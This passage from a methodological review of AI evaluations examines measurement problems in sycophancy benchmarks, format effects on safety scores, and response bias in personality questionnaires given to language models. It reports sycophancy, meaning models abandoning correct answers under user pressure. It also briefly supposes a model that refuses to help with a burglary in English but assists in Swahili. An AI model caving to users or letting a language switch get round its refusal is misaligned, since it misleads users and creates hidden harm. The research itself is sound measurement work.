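In three of the five conditions, the timing effect was the opposite of the published one. On multiple-choice questions, for example, early objections caused less sycophancy than later ones when both named an answer. Llama's follow rate was 44% when the objection came first and 77% when it came afterwards. SycEval instead compares the early objection with a later one that doesn't name an answer, which had a follow rate of only 28%, so early objections appear to cause more sycophancy.

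Some of the rise in the follow rate when an objection names an answer comes from how the rate is defined, because a model can match an unnamed answer only by coincidence. The share of correct answers that a model drops is a fairer measure. For Llama, this share rose from 29% to 59% when the objection named an answer. For Qwen3-4B, it stayed at 1% to 2%, so naming an answer made that model accept more of the user's correct answers without making it drop more of its own.

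Llama's free-text results are the best evidence that naming an answer was responsible. The effect was nearly 50 points at the two lowest strengths, but only 4 to 6 points, and not significant, at the two highest, where SycEval's own wording already names an answer.

Naming an answer also distorts measurements of whether models give in more as users insist more. Llama's follow rate rose from 59% to 83% across the four strengths of objection, but the largest step, 17 points, came at the strength where both kinds of objection begin to name an answer.

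The auditors also moved an instruction about answer format, such as replying with only a letter, from the objection to the original question, with slightly different wording. On 36 shared questions, this raised caving by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B. The difference between the models (p = 0.0059) remained significant after correcting for the study's six main tests, but not after correcting for all 41 comparisons.

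In free text, where the auditors moved the instruction without rewording it, caving fell by 5.1 points in Llama and hardly changed in Qwen3-4B (+0.7). The position of an instruction therefore seems to matter for some models and not others, although the opposite effects in the two Qwen models need replication.

The audit covers three small open models, and the reversal occurred in only two of them. It shows that SycEval's comparison can't isolate timing, but not that timing has the opposite effect in the larger commercial models Fanous and colleagues tested. The more serious problem for a nomological network is that the same change of wording affected models by such different amounts. Raising every model's score equally would leave correlations across models unchanged, but raising some scores by 14 points and others by 49 can alter them.

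### Choosing a letter or writing an answer

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. Scores on the open version were 19.6 points higher for sycophancy, 5.7 points higher on TruthfulQA and 4.8 points higher on BBQ (higher is better on all three). On the MMLU knowledge test, they were 9.2 points lower, so the open format doesn't make every test easier.

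The table shows the share of replies on the sycophancy questions that were not sycophantic.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 ranks first on multiple choice, while Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on open answers. The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.80, though with five models that could be chance. A program marked the multiple-choice letters and an LLM judge marked the open answers, so the scoring changed along with the format. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps between formats to the whole procedure rather than to the models' underlying safety. Having the judge mark both versions would help separate the effect of format from that of scoring.

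A test's format can also change without anyone noticing. Gringras ran the models inside software that splits a question into parts and sends them to several copies of a model. Safety scores fell by 7.3 points on average, but the software had usually dropped the answer options before sending the parts. On a sample of TruthfulQA and BBQ questions, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss in four of five models. Someone who saw only the original scores might have concluded that the software made the models less safe.

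Multiple-choice questions and open requests may measure different constructs when they concern dangerous knowledge. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) argues that a multiple-choice score can measure what a model knows about hazardous subjects without measuring whether it would refuse an open request. If so, the two formats lack even configural invariance, and no adjustment for format would make their scores comparable.

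### Questionnaires written for people

Giving a human personality questionnaire to a language model assumes invariance between people and models. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, rejected that assumption, partly because models' answers didn't form the five separate traits (the "Big Five") that psychologists find in people.

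*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) repeated the check on 244 models from 49 families, using statements adapted for language models. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Comparing models before and after instruction tuning suggested that tuning shifts scores towards socially desirable traits, which might explain some of the merging.

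Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the remaining difference between models comes from response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the statement says. On a five-point scale, their model for neuroticism amounts to:

- answer to "I worry about things" = trait + bias + error
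- answer to "I keep my cool" = (6 − trait) + bias + error

A model with an average neuroticism of 3 and a bias of +1 toward agreeing answers 4 both to statements that describe a neurotic person and to statements that describe a calm one. It looks neurotic if the questionnaire contains only the first kind of statement, and calm if it contains only the second.

Answers to the two kinds of statement should correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism, the correlation (*r*) was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among 56 language models. Bias accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the variance from the two sources, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, its share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

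These percentages describe differences between models, not how much bias determines each model's answers. Bias can account for a large share partly because models hardly differ in the trait. But the bias itself was also larger than in people for most traits, and it was smaller in the ten commercial models than in the open ones. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so sycophancy doesn't explain the bias.

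High reliability does not rule out response bias. Across 29 personality and risk tests, the more evenly a test balanced regular and reversed items, the less consistent the models' answers were (*r* = −0.95). Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 on tests with almost no reversed items, but fell below zero on some balanced ones. A stable bias can also make a profile look like a genuine personality. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that repeated questionnaires contain stable information about which model is answering, but a consistent tendency to choose high numbers would identify a model just as well as a trait would.

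### When sensitivity to format is part of the construct

A test is supposed to measure some kinds of sensitivity to wording. Sycophancy is by definition a response to what the user believes, so a model that follows users more when they name an answer may simply be showing sycophancy. SycEval mistakenly attributed this effect to timing. But no theory of sycophancy predicts that moving a format instruction should affect the score, so that effect is better treated as method variance.

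A difference between languages can be measurement error for one construct and central to another. Suppose a model gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English. A researcher measuring the model's medical knowledge might reasonably adjust for language, but a researcher studying bias shouldn't, because the adjustment would remove the unequal treatment of Swahili speakers from the score. If a model refuses to help with a burglary in English but agrees in Swahili, averaging its harmfulness scores over both languages would hide that it is dangerous in Swahili.

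Researchers can settle most of these cases by listing the test's features in advance and noting whether the theory predicts that each one will affect the score. Features that vary in ordinary use, such as language or whether users name an answer, should also vary in the test, with separate scores for each version. Lettered options and other features that exist only for the grader's convenience should have little effect. If the effect is large, the researcher can check which version of the test better predicts what the model does in real conversations.
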